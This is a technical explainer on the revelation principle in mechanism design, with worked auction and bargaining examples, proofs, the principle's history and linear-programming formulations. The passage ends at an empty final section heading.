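# The Revelation Principle and Agent Types Defined by Choices

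## Mechanisms, types and preferences

The revelation principle is a theorem in mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. An auctioneer does not know what the bidders would pay, and a town council deciding on a bridge does not know how much each resident wants it. They can ask, but people answer in whatever way serves them best. The designer could try many kinds of rules, including sealed bids, rising prices, haggling, and votes in several stages. The revelation principle states that whatever a designer can achieve under some set of rules, with every participant pursuing their own interest, the designer can also achieve by asking participants directly for their private information, under rules that give them no reason to lie. The designer can therefore consider only rules of this kind.

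An exact statement needs some vocabulary, which a very small auction is enough to illustrate.

### One object, two buyers

A seller has one object, and two buyers, 1 and 2, want it. Each buyer values the object at between 0 and 100, and only that buyer knows the exact value. An *outcome* x specifies who gets the object and what each buyer pays, and X is the set of all outcomes.

Agent i's private information is their *type*, θᵢ. In the auction, a type is a value, so θ₁ = 60 means that the object is worth 60 to buyer 1. More generally, a type covers whatever distinguishes one possible version of an agent from another, namely preferences and, where they matter, beliefs. The *type space* Θᵢ is the set of types the designer allows for agent i, which in the auction is the numbers from 0 to 100. A *type profile* θ lists one type for each agent, and θ₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i's type.

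A *mechanism* consists of a set of messages Mᵢ for each agent and a rule g that turns the messages sent, m, into an outcome g(m). *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) calls this a "game form" rather than a game because it leaves out the players' preferences over outcomes. The distinction matters in practice because a seller can choose the rules of a sale but not what the buyers want.

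Sealed-bid auctions are mechanisms in which each buyer's message is a number. The higher bidder gets the object in both the *first-price* auction, where she pays her own bid, and the *second-price* auction, where she pays the other buyer's bid. *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), a set of Brown University lecture notes, also describes the Japanese auction, in which the auctioneer raises the price in small steps and at each step asks who is still interested, until at most one buyer remains. A buyer's message in this auction is a series of yeses, possibly followed by a no.

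If the seller accepts any bid from 0 to 100, both sealed-bid auctions are *direct mechanisms*, because each bidder's only message is a report of their own type. The Japanese auction is *indirect*. Bidders in a direct mechanism may still misreport their types.

How will the buyers behave? A *strategy* sᵢ fixes a message sᵢ(θᵢ) for every type agent i might have, and a utility function uᵢ(x; θᵢ) attaches a number to each outcome for an agent of type θᵢ. In the auction, take that number to be the value of what the buyer gets minus what the buyer pays. Preferences that allow such a representation are *quasilinear*. A strategy is *dominant* if it is at least as good as any other whatever the other agents do:

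uᵢ(g(sᵢ(θᵢ), m₋ᵢ); θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ); θᵢ) for all θᵢ, mᵢ and m₋ᵢ.

In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. Suppose the object is worth 60 to buyer 1. If buyer 2 bids 44, buyer 1 wins with any bid above 44, pays 44 and gains 16, while a bid below 44 gains her nothing. If buyer 2 bids 80, she can win only by paying 80, a loss of 20. A bid of 60 is therefore optimal in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to any other bid by buyer 2.

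In the first-price auction a bid of 60 would gain her nothing even if it won. She should bid less, but how much less depends on what she expects of buyer 2. Here the *prior* comes in, the probability distribution from which types are assumed to come. Let the two values be independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Strategies form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if each is optimal given the others' strategies and the agent's beliefs about the others' types:

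E[uᵢ(g(sᵢ(θᵢ), s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)); θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(g(mᵢ, s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)); θᵢ) | θᵢ] for all θᵢ and mᵢ,

where E[· | θᵢ] is the average over the others' types, weighted by what agent i believes about them. Suppose buyer 2 bids half his value. His bid is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 50, a bid of b up to 50 from buyer 1 wins with probability b/50, and her expected gain is (60 − b) × b/50. That expression peaks at b = 30, where it equals 18; bids of 20 and 40 both yield 16. For a general value the peak is at θ₁/2, so an equilibrium results when both buyers bid half their values. Neither strategy is dominant. Had buyer 1 known that the rival bid was 10, she would have done better with 11 than with 30.

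The calculation is demanding because, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out, each agent has to work out how the others' messages vary with their types. The standard model therefore assumes that the probabilities are common knowledge among the players and the designer. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the designer could achieve this by, for example, publishing historical frequencies.

The designer's goal is a *social choice function* f, which assigns an outcome f(θ) to every type profile θ. A mechanism *implements* f if it has an equilibrium in which the outcome is always f(θ). Leaving ties aside, the second-price auction implements "the buyer with the higher value gets the object and pays the other's value", and the first-price auction implements "the buyer with the higher value gets the object and pays half of that value". *Full implementation* is a stronger condition, requiring the prescribed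 outcome in every equilibrium. The second-price auction does not meet it, because it is also a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for buyer 1 always to bid 100 and buyer 2 always to bid 0. Buyer 2 could win only by paying 100, and buyer 1 gets the object for nothing, whatever buyer 2's value. Terminology varies, and Dasgupta and colleagues use "implement" for a condition on every equilibrium and "truthful implementation" for the weaker notion that a direct mechanism has a truthful equilibrium.

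A direct mechanism is *incentive compatible* if truthful reporting, sᵢ(θᵢ) = θᵢ for every agent i, is an equilibrium, and *strategy-proof* if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. The second-price auction has both properties, and the first-price auction has neither.

### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

The auction calculations used utility numbers, but a buyer has only a preference to report, which is a ranking of outcomes. Many utility functions represent the same preference.

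Buyer 1 values the object at 60 and has three possible outcomes: she gets it for 24, gets it for 44, or gets nothing and pays nothing. Value minus payment gives u = 36, 16 and 0. The square roots, w = 6, 4 and 0, rank the outcomes in the same order, as any increasing transformation of u would. If the seller only needs to know which of two definite outcomes she prefers, u and w are interchangeable.

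They differ over lotteries, for example when she can choose between the object for 44 and a coin toss between the best and worst of the three outcomes.

| Outcome for buyer 1 | u | w = √u | 2u + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object for 24 | 36 | 6 | 77 |
| Object for 44 | 16 | 4 | 37 |
| No object, no payment | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Coin toss between the object for 24 and no object (expected utility) | 18 | 3 | 41 |

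A buyer who maximises the expected value of u takes the coin toss (18 against 16), while one who maximises the expected value of w takes the sure purchase (4 against 3). The last column is a positive affine transformation of u, meaning that u is multiplied by a positive number and a constant is added. Expected values change in the same way, so the buyer makes the same choice as under u.

Only positive affine transformations of a utility function preserve its ranking of all lotteries. Let p be the probability at which the buyer is indifferent between the object for 44 and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Under u, p is 16/36, or 4/9; under w, it is 4/6, or 2/3. Two functions that rank all lotteries alike must agree on p for every intermediate outcome. Once the numbers for the best and worst outcomes are fixed, these probabilities determine all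 the others, so the two functions can differ only in scale and starting point. *Ordinal* information is the ranking of outcomes, and *cardinal* information also includes the ranking of lotteries over them. A function whose expected values represent both rankings is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, named after the founders of game theory.

Which kind of preference matters depends on the equilibrium concept. In the second-price auction, a w-buyer with value 60 bids 60, just as a u-buyer does, because that bid is at least as good as any other against each possible rival bid, and each comparison is between definite outcomes. In the first-price auction, every bid is a lottery. Against a rival who bids half his value, the w-buyer maximises √(60 − b) × b/50 and bids 40 where the u-buyer bids 30, accepting a smaller gain for a better chance of winning. Likewise, Dasgupta and colleagues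 need only preference orderings for their general dominant-strategy result, but use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for the Bayesian one.

### What one choice reveals

A seller can observe a buyer's choices but not her preferences. *Revealed preference* is the inference that an option someone chose is at least as good for them as any other option that was available. The available options make up the *menu*. In a mechanism, an agent's menu is the set of outcomes they can obtain by varying their own message while the others' messages stay fixed. When buyer 2 bids 44 in the second-price auction, buyer 1's menu, ignoring ties, is getting the object for 44 or getting nothing. If she buys, and chose knowingly, then the object for 44 is at least as good for her as nothing, so her value is at least 44.

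The choice establishes nothing more. The buyer may have been indifferent, and her value may be 45 or 95. Buying also does not distinguish the u-buyer from the w-buyer, since both prefer this purchase to nothing. To tell them apart, the seller would have to put a lottery on the menu. Inferring what she would pick from another menu requires assuming some consistency between choices. The usual assumption is contraction consistency, under which a chosen option remains chosen when unchosen ones are removed.

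A sealed bid reveals more than one purchase. Buyer 1 bids without seeing her menu, so a second-price bid of 60 is in effect an instruction to buy at any price below 60 and refuse at any price above it. In this auction, reporting a type is equivalent to stating a pattern of choices. A first-price bid is harder to interpret. Against a rival who bids half his value, a bid of 30 is optimal for both a u-buyer with value 60 and a w-buyer with value 45.

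### The principle and its history

For any equilibrium of any mechanism, whether in dominant strategies or Bayesian Nash, there is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the same kind and leads to the same outcome for every type profile. In the direct mechanism, the designer does for each agent what their reported type would have done in the original. Theorists mostly use the result to show that no mechanism can implement a given social choice function, which follows if no incentive compatible direct mechanism yields it.

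Mechanism design grew out of an argument about socialism. Myerson (2007) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, that economists of the 1930s disputed whether central planning could match markets while having a theory only of markets. Friedrich Hayek proposed in 1945 that economists compare institutions by how well they communicate knowledge scattered among many people, and Leonid Hurwicz expressed that proposal mathematically. According to the prize committee's survey, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. Early work mainly studied how much communication and computation mechanisms required. In 1972 Hurwicz added incentive compatibility, which then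 meant that truth-telling is a dominant strategy, and proved that in a standard exchange economy no incentive-compatible mechanism can guarantee efficient outcomes while leaving nobody worse off for taking part.

According to the committee, the first version of the revelation principle came from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who was working on voting. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), he confirmed a conjecture that every significant voting system without an element of chance sometimes rewards a voter for misrepresenting their preferences. He did so by proving the more general result that only a trivial game form (one with a dictator or fewer than three possible outcomes) guarantees every player a dominant strategy whatever their utilities.

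Because dominant strategies were so scarce, theorists turned to Bayesian equilibrium, for which John Harsanyi had supplied the model in 1967. Several then reached the Bayesian principle independently: Robert Rosenthal, Bengt Holmström, Roger Myerson, Milton Harris with Robert Townsend, and Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin. Their publication dates run from 1977 to 1981 but do not reliably show who came first. Myerson's *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, for example, appeared as a discussion paper in 1977 and as a journal article in 1979. Myerson later extended the principle to hidden actions, such as a manager's unobserved effort, and to mechanisms with several stages. In the extended version, a mediator collects confidential reports and privately recommends an action to each person, and honesty and obedience together must form an equilibrium.

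The construction reproduces one equilibrium, under assumptions about what the designer knows and can do. Hammond (1989), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, complains that readers often treat the principle as a sufficient condition for implementation when it is only a necessary one, since the truthful equilibrium may be one of several and not the most plausible. A designer therefore cannot always assume that asking agents for their types loses nothing.

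Hammond defines an agent's "intrinsic type" as the features that would determine behaviour in a decision with no other players, which comes close to defining a type by its choices. The proof also compares only what agents would choose. But the u-buyer and the w-buyer with value 60 choose alike in one auction and differently in the other. So a designer who identifies types with choice behaviour has to settle which choices count, and how consistent they must be for the proof to hold.

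## How to replace any mechanism with a direct one

The construction starts from a mechanism that already has an equilibrium and changes only who works out the messages. Brown University's notes illustrate it with a variant of the second-price auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. Bidding half one's value is a dominant strategy. If the highest rival bid is b, the winner pays 2b, so a bidder wants to win exactly when b is below half her value, and bidding half her value achieves that. A designer can build a truthful version of this auction in five steps.

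1. Fix the mechanism and one of its equilibria. Take the equilibrium in which everyone bids half their value.
2. Write down the message that each type sends in that equilibrium. A bidder with value 60 bids 30, and one with value 44 bids 22.
3. Define a direct mechanism in which agents report types, and the designer converts each report into the message from step 2 and applies the original rule. A report of 60 becomes a bid of 30.
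4. Check that no false report gains. If the bidder with value 60 reports 80, the designer enters a bid of 40 for her. She could have bid 40 herself in the original auction, and it would have done no better than 30.
5. Check that the outcome is unchanged. Truthful reports of 60 and 44 become bids of 30 and 22, so the first bidder wins and pays 44, exactly as before.

The highest report now wins, and the winner pays twice half of the second-highest report, which is the second-highest report itself. So the direct version of this auction is the ordinary second-price auction.

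### The proof

Let the mechanism have message sets Mᵢ and rule g, and let s be one of its equilibria. Write θ̂ᵢ for agent i's report, which may be true or false, and define the direct mechanism's rule by

h(θ̂) = g(s₁(θ̂₁), …, sₙ(θ̂ₙ)).

If everyone reports truthfully, the outcome is h(θ) = g(s(θ)), the same as in the original equilibrium. The remaining step is to show that truthful reporting is an equilibrium, which the proofs in a set of contract-theory notes on MIT OpenCourseWare do by substitution.

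Take dominant strategies first. Because s is dominant, for every type θᵢ, every message mᵢ and every m₋ᵢ,

uᵢ(g(sᵢ(θᵢ), m₋ᵢ); θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ); θᵢ).

Since this holds for all messages, it holds for the ones the designer would send after some set of reports. Put mᵢ = sᵢ(θ̂ᵢ) and m₋ᵢ = s₋ᵢ(θ̂₋ᵢ). By the definition of h, the inequality becomes

uᵢ(h(θᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ); θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(h(θ̂ᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ); θᵢ) for all θᵢ, θ̂ᵢ and θ̂₋ᵢ.

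Truth is therefore at least as good as any lie whatever the others report, so the direct mechanism is strategy-proof.

For Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the starting inequality is weaker, because sᵢ(θᵢ) only has to be optimal on average, against others who play s₋ᵢ:

E[uᵢ(g(sᵢ(θᵢ), s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)); θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(g(mᵢ, s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)); θᵢ) | θᵢ] for all θᵢ and mᵢ.

Putting mᵢ = sᵢ(θ̂ᵢ) gives

E[uᵢ(h(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ); θᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(h(θ̂ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ); θᵢ) | θᵢ] for all θᵢ and θ̂ᵢ.

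This means that reporting truthfully is optimal for agent i if the others are truthful and agent i's beliefs about their types are the ones in the original equilibrium. If either condition fails, truth-telling may not be optimal. Truth-telling in the direct mechanism is the same kind of equilibrium as the original and is no more robust.

In both proofs, the original inequality holds for every message in Mᵢ, while the substitution uses only messages that some type sends. An agent's menu in the direct mechanism is therefore a subset of her old menu that still contains her old choice. If she maximises a fixed utility function, her old choice remains optimal when other options are removed. The proofs would fail at this step for agents whose choices violate contraction consistency.

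### The first-price auction with uniform values

The first-price auction is a better test of the construction than the doubled second-price auction, because its equilibrium takes some work to find. Let two buyers have independent values, each uniform on [0, 1], and look for an increasing bidding function b, with b(0) = 0, that both buyers use. The derivation in UIC's *Auctions*, lecture notes from the University of Illinois Chicago, starts from what a buyer with value v would earn by bidding as though her value were r. She would win whenever the rival's value is below r, which has probability r, and would pay b(r). Her expected gain is

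u(r, v) = r(v − b(r)).

In equilibrium she cannot improve on r = v, so the derivative of u with respect to r is zero there:

v − b(v) − v·b′(v) = 0.

The sum b(v) + v·b′(v) is the derivative of v·b(v), so that derivative equals v. Integrating from 0 gives v·b(v) = v²/2, or b(v) = v/2.

This is the half-value bid from the earlier auction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With n buyers instead of two, each bids (n − 1)/n of their value. This result appears in Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, and Brown University's *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2025) proves it.

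The direct mechanism follows from step 3. The seller asks both buyers for their values, gives the object to the one with the higher report and charges that buyer half the report. A buyer with value v who reports r earns (v − r/2)r, assuming the rival is honest. For v = 0.8:

| Report r | Chance of winning | Payment if she wins | Gain if she wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
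| 0.8 (true) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Reporting truthfully is best for a buyer with any value v, because the expected payoff from reporting r is (v − r/2)r = v²/2 − (r − v)²/2, which is largest at r = v. Reporting a value 0.2 too high or too low lowers the buyer's expected payoff by 0.02. The seller earns ⅓ on average in both the original and the direct mechanism, because each pair of values leads to the same winner and the same price.

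The construction moves the shading, or bidding below one's value, from the buyers to the price rule. To set that rule, the seller has to know how much the buyers would shade. A price of half the winning report is right only for two buyers and this prior. For three buyers with uniform values, the price would be two thirds of the winning report.

Truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy here, just as bidding half one's value was not in the original auction.

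### Equilibria in which agents randomise

So far each type has sent one definite message. In some equilibria a type chooses between messages at random, so the designer has to randomise on the agent's behalf.

In a bargaining example from Myerson's Nobel lecture, a seller has an object worth either $0 or $80 to him, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each knows only their own value, and all four combinations are equally likely. Myerson calls a trader "weak" if they would trade at a wider range of prices (the seller at $0, the buyer at $100) and "strong" otherwise. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's reported value is higher, recommends a trade at the price halfway between the two. The price is $50 if both report being weak, $10 if only the seller does, and $90 if only the buyer does. Either trader can refuse a trade that would lose them money.

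Honesty is not an equilibrium of this plan. If the buyer is honest, a weak seller expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 50 = 30 from telling the truth and ½ × 90 = 45 from claiming to be strong. The plan does have a symmetric equilibrium, in which strong types are honest and weak types admit their weakness with probability 0.4. A weak seller then faces a buyer who reports weak with probability 0.2, so he expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 from honesty and 0.2 × 90 = 18 from claiming to be strong. He is indifferent and therefore willing to randomise, as is the weak buyer.

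In the direct version, the mediator collects the true types and tosses the weighted coins himself.

| True types | What the direct mechanism does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Trade at $50 with probability 0.16, at $10 with probability 0.24, at $90 with probability 0.24; otherwise no trade |
| Only the seller weak | Trade at $10 with probability 0.4 |
| Only the buyer weak | Trade at $90 with probability 0.4 |
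| Both strong | No trade |

A weak seller who reports honestly earns ½ × 4 + ½ × 32 = 18, and one who claims to be strong also earns ½ × 36 = 18. Honesty is now an equilibrium, though the weak seller is indifferent between the two reports.

The general formula has the same shape. Let σᵢ(mᵢ | θᵢ) be the probability that type θᵢ sends message mᵢ. After reports θ̂, the direct mechanism selects outcome x with probability

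h(x | θ̂) = Σₘ σ₁(m₁ | θ̂₁) × … × σₙ(mₙ | θ̂ₙ) × g(x | m),

where g(x | m) is the probability that the original rule assigns to x after messages m. The proof carries over because expected utility is an average over these probabilities. The MIT notes avoid the extra notation by counting every mixture of messages as a message in its own right.

This step needs a designer who can randomise and whom the agents trust to do so honestly. Roland Strausz showed in 2003 that a deterministic mechanism can have a mixed equilibrium whose outcome no deterministic direct mechanism reproduces. *Deterministic Mechanisms, the Revelation Principle, and Ex-Post Constraints* (Jarman and Meisner, 2017) recovers part of the result for dominant strategies. If a mixture of messages is dominant for a type, each message in it must be dominant, or the agent would do better to drop the worse ones. The designer can therefore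 pick her preferred combination of these messages for each type profile and build a deterministic direct mechanism from it. She does at least as well under every type profile, though the new mechanism does not copy the original outcome. Any further constraints, such as a budget, must hold whatever the agents do.

### Honesty and obedience

Myerson extended the principle to hidden actions by adding a stage at the end of the construction. After collecting the confidential reports, the mediator works out the message each agent would have sent in the original equilibrium, what the original mechanism would then have done and told each agent, and the action each agent would have taken in response. The mediator then privately recommends that action to each agent. If an agent could gain by lying to the mediator or ignoring the recommendation, they could also have gained by departing from their strategy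 in the original game, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

The condition for honesty and obedience to be an equilibrium is a longer version of the earlier inequality. Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, state it for finite sets of types and actions. Let μ(a | θ) be the probability that the mediator recommends the action profile a after reports θ, with any decision the designer controls directly included in a. Let p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) be agent i's beliefs. Then for every true type θᵢ, every report θ̂ᵢ and every function δ from recommended to actual actions,

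Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) μ(a | θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) μ(a | θ̂ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) uᵢ(δ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ, θ),

with both sums over all θ₋ᵢ and a. The function δ is a plan for what to do after each possible recommendation. The inequality has to cover lying and disobeying together, because a manager might gain nothing by misdescribing a project and then working as recommended, and nothing by slacking after an honest report, yet gain by doing both.

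The mediator can be useful even if nobody has private information. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, adapts a game from Robert Aumann in which player 1 chooses x₁ or y₁, player 2 chooses x₂ or y₂, and the payoffs (player 1's first) are:

| | x₂ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| y₁ | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

Without communication, the game has three equilibria: (x₁, x₂), (y₁, y₂), and a mixed one in which each player chooses each action half the time. The mixed equilibrium gives both players 2.5. They can do better by tossing a coin they both see and playing (x₁, x₂) on heads and (y₁, y₂) on tails, which gives each an average of 3. Neither wants to deviate after seeing the coin, since both plans are equilibria. The players can't sustain a fixed plan that gives (4, 4), because player 1 would switch to x₁ and get 5.

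A mediator can get part of the way there. Suppose the mediator picks (x₁, x₂), (y₁, x₂) or (y₁, y₂) with probability ⅓ each and tells each player only their own action. If player 1 hears x₁, the mediator must have picked (x₁, x₂), so obeying yields 5 and switching to y₁ yields 4. If player 1 hears y₁, player 2 is equally likely to have heard x₂ or y₂, so obeying yields (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and switching to x₁ yields (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. The same reasoning applies to player 2. Neither player gains by disobeying, so both obey, and each player's average payoff is (5 + 4 + 1)/3, or about 3.33.

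The plan depends on player 1 not knowing which action the mediator recommends to player 2. If the mediator announced both actions, player 1 would disobey whenever the announcement was (y₁, x₂).

No other plan can give both players more than 3.33. By symmetry, we need only consider plans that put the same probability a on (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂). The remaining probability, c = 1 − 2a, goes on (y₁, x₂), because probability on the (0, 0) cell adds to neither player's payoff and relaxes no constraint. Each player's payoff is then 6a + 4c. After hearing y₁, player 1 compares 4c + a from obeying with 5c from playing x₁, so obedience requires c ≤ a. Substituting for c, the payoff is 4 − 2a, which is highest at the smallest a that obedience allows, ⅓.

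Aumann had defined plans of this kind in 1974 under the name *correlated equilibrium*. In a game without private information, the reporting stage drops out and the long inequality reduces to obedience alone:

Σ μ(a)[uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(eᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every player i, recommended action aᵢ and alternative eᵢ,

with the sum over the others' actions a₋ᵢ. These inequalities define correlated equilibrium, so the incentive-compatible plan generalises Aumann's concept to players who know different things. When agents have private information and the mediator controls no decision directly, Forges and colleagues call the result a *communication equilibrium*.

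The extension holds for Nash equilibrium, even in multistage games, but it can fail under stricter equilibrium concepts. One of these, sequential equilibrium, requires players to behave sensibly even after events that should never happen in equilibrium, with beliefs that small mistakes could explain. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) constructs a case where honesty and obedience no longer suffice. Player 2 is supposed to punish player 1 after a certain event, but wants to do so only if he is convinced that player 1 made a particular mistake. If player 1 had made that mistake, he would misreport it to escape punishment, so the mediator's advice to punish cannot convince player 2. The remedy is to let the mediator send player 1 an extra message, a "free pass", that promises to disregard whatever he reports. The mediator never sends it in equilibrium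 but could send it by mistake. Player 1 would then have no reason to hide his own mistake, so player 2 can reasonably believe that player 1 made it. A direct mechanism cannot include this message because its mediator can send only recommended actions.

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the problem disappears if there is only one agent, or if agents have private information or hidden actions but not both. In the general case, a designer can still find the achievable outcomes with direct communication by computing the Nash equilibria in which everyone takes only actions that some reasonable belief could justify.

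### From a search over games to a list of inequalities

Without the reduction, a designer looking for the best mechanism would have to consider every possible set of messages, number of rounds and rule, and solve each resulting game for its equilibria. With the reduction, the messages are the agents' types and the equilibrium is honest reporting, so the designer only has to find the rule.

If types and outcomes are finite, the rule is a table of probabilities μ(x | θ), one for each outcome and type profile. Suppose the designer's payoff from outcome x at profile θ is w(x, θ). The problem is then to maximise

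Σ p(θ) μ(x | θ) w(x, θ)

over all such tables, subject to

Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) [μ(x | θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) − μ(x | θ̂ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)] uᵢ(x; θᵢ) ≥ 0 for every agent i, true type θᵢ and report θ̂ᵢ,

with μ(x | θ) ≥ 0 and Σₓ μ(x | θ) = 1 for every θ. The payoffs and beliefs are known numbers, and each unknown appears only multiplied by such numbers. This makes the problem a linear programme, a type of optimisation that standard software solves quickly. Participation constraints, which ensure that no type would rather stay away, add further linear inequalities.

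The designer's problem stays linear when agents take hidden actions. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives Myerson's programme for a single agent who sees the designer's decision before acting. The most an agent could gain by disobeying is a maximum over known payoffs, so the designer can compute it before solving the programme.

Myerson's bargaining example shows the method at work on a problem small enough to solve by hand. Myerson looks for the best plan that treats the two traders alike. Two weak traders always trade at $50, and two strong ones never trade. When a weak trader meets a strong one, they trade with probability q, at a price that leaves the weak trader a profit of y. Two constraints matter:

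- A strong buyer values the object at $20 and pays y, so she will take part only if y ≤ 20. The strong seller's constraint is the same.
- A weak trader must not gain by claiming strength, so ½qy + ½ × 50 ≥ ½q(100 − y).

Replacing the product qy with a single unknown t, the weak trader's expected profit from meeting a strong trader, makes the constraints linear. They become t ≤ 20q and 50q ≤ 25 + t. Together they imply 30q ≤ 25, so a weak and a strong trader can trade with probability at most ⅚, and reaching that maximum requires y = 20.

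A weak trader expects 33.33 under this plan, whether he tells the truth or lies, compared with 18 in the symmetric equilibrium of the halfway-price plan. Strong traders do slightly worse, earning nothing instead of 2, but a trader who does not yet know his type expects 16.67 instead of 10. Trade takes place two thirds of the time instead of 36 per cent. A mutually beneficial trade still fails with probability 1/12, and no plan of this form avoids that loss.

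The reports must again be confidential. If a weak seller learned, before making his own report, that the buyer had reported weak, he could claim to be strong and expect ⅚ × 80 = 66.67 instead of 50.

The size of the programme depends on the equilibrium concept. For two agents, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, count |Θ₁|²|Θ₂| + |Θ₁||Θ₂|² incentive inequalities for dominant strategies and |Θ₁|² + |Θ₂|² for Bayesian Nash equilibrium. With ten types each, these come to 2,000 and 200. Dominant strategies require a separate comparison for each report the other agent might make, whereas Bayesian equilibrium averages over those reports. The number of agents is a greater difficulty, because ten agents with ten types each have ten billion type profiles, and the table needs a row of probabilities for each profile. *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*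 (2010) notes that this approach becomes infeasible for auctions with many bidders.

Randomisation matters for computation as well as for the proof. Requiring the mechanism to be deterministic, with only zeros and ones in its table, turns the linear programme into an integer programme. *Open problem* (2026) reviews the consequences. With a constant number of agents, a computer can find the best randomised mechanism in polynomial time, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard in many cases, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. This problem is NP-hard even with a single agent if the designer wants to maximise welfare and cannot use payments. But if the designer can charge payments, need not balance the budget and does not count the payments as a loss, a generalisation of the second-price auction is optimal, so no search is needed. In auctions with two bidders, at least one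 optimal solution to the linear programme is deterministic.

The reduction to honest reports is still very useful. When agents can tell only some lies, the principle can fail, and *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best mechanism is then NP-hard, even with randomisation.

### What "without loss" asserts

Economists usually introduce a direct mechanism with the phrase "without loss of generality". Forges and colleagues give the phrase an exact meaning. Every Nash equilibrium of every mechanism produces an outcome, which is a table of what happens for each type profile. The set of all these outcomes is identical to the set of incentive-compatible direct mechanisms. The construction shows that every equilibrium outcome is in that set. The converse holds because an incentive-compatible direct mechanism is itself a mechanism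 with an honest equilibrium. The designer's highest payoff over all equilibrium outcomes therefore equals the highest payoff over incentive-compatible direct mechanisms.

The revelation principle applies to one equilibrium at a time. The halfway-price plan has two equilibria besides the symmetric one. In one, the seller is honest and the buyer always claims to be strong. A weak seller then sells at $10, a strong seller does not sell, and neither trader can gain by changing their report. In the other, the buyer is honest, the seller always claims to be strong, and they trade at $90 whenever the buyer is weak. The construction turns the plan into three different direct mechanisms, depending on which equilibrium the designer starts from, so "the direct version" of a mechanism is defined only for a given equilibrium. Each direct mechanism reproduces the equilibrium it was built from but need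 not reproduce the others, and it may have untruthful equilibria of its own.

The equality also concerns only which outcomes are possible, and a designer may have other reasons to prefer one procedure to another. According to the MIT notes, direct mechanisms are rare in practice, and an indirect one may be simpler, harder for colluding agents to exploit, or free of unwanted equilibria. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the usual method as a detour in which the theorist finds the best direct mechanism and then translates it back into a realistic one. The translation is sometimes easy. When the buyer always claims to be strong, the direct mechanism ignores the buyer's report and trades at $10 if the seller reports weak. A mediator could get the same outcome by fixing the price at $10 and letting the seller decide whether to sell.

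## What the proof assumes about how agents choose

The proof that we can consider only direct mechanisms without loss of generality uses one kind of comparison, in which each type finds its own message at least as good as the messages that other types send. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences states this comparison in its short proof as a preference for one message over another, without a utility function.

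### What happens to the utility numbers

The proof uses utility functions only to write down this comparison. Each type's constraint contains only that type's own utility function, which appears on both sides. Multiplying that function by a positive number and adding a constant therefore does not affect whether any constraint holds, and the number and constant may differ across types. If truth is a dominant strategy and all outcomes are definite, any increasing transformation leaves the constraints intact.

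The direct version of the first-price auction shows both the invariance and its limit. If the rival is honest, a buyer with value 0.8 has expected utility of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.30 from reporting 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Replacing u with 2u + 5 changes these figures to 5.60, 5.64 and 5.60, so honesty is still best. With √u in place of u, honesty yields 0.8 × √0.4, or about 0.51, while reporting 1.0 yields √0.3, or about 0.55, so the buyer lies. The theorem still holds, because √u describes a buyer with different preferences over lotteries, who would also have bid differently in the original auction, and the seller would need a different price rule for her.

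If each type sends one definite message, the Bayesian proof does not need expected utility. For an agent, each message yields a list of outcomes, one for each type profile the others might have. Decision theorists call such a list an *act*. The proof compares the act from her own type's message with the acts from other types' messages, so it works with any fixed ranking of acts.

Expected utility matters once agents randomise. Suppose an agent is indifferent between two messages and sends each half the time, but would rather have either of the resulting lotteries outright than toss a coin between them. The direct mechanism gives her the coin toss if she reports her type honestly. If some other type always sends one of the two messages, she does better by reporting that type. Finding the best mechanism by linear programming also requires expected utility, because without it the constraints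 are not linear in the probabilities.

### Types as patterns of choice

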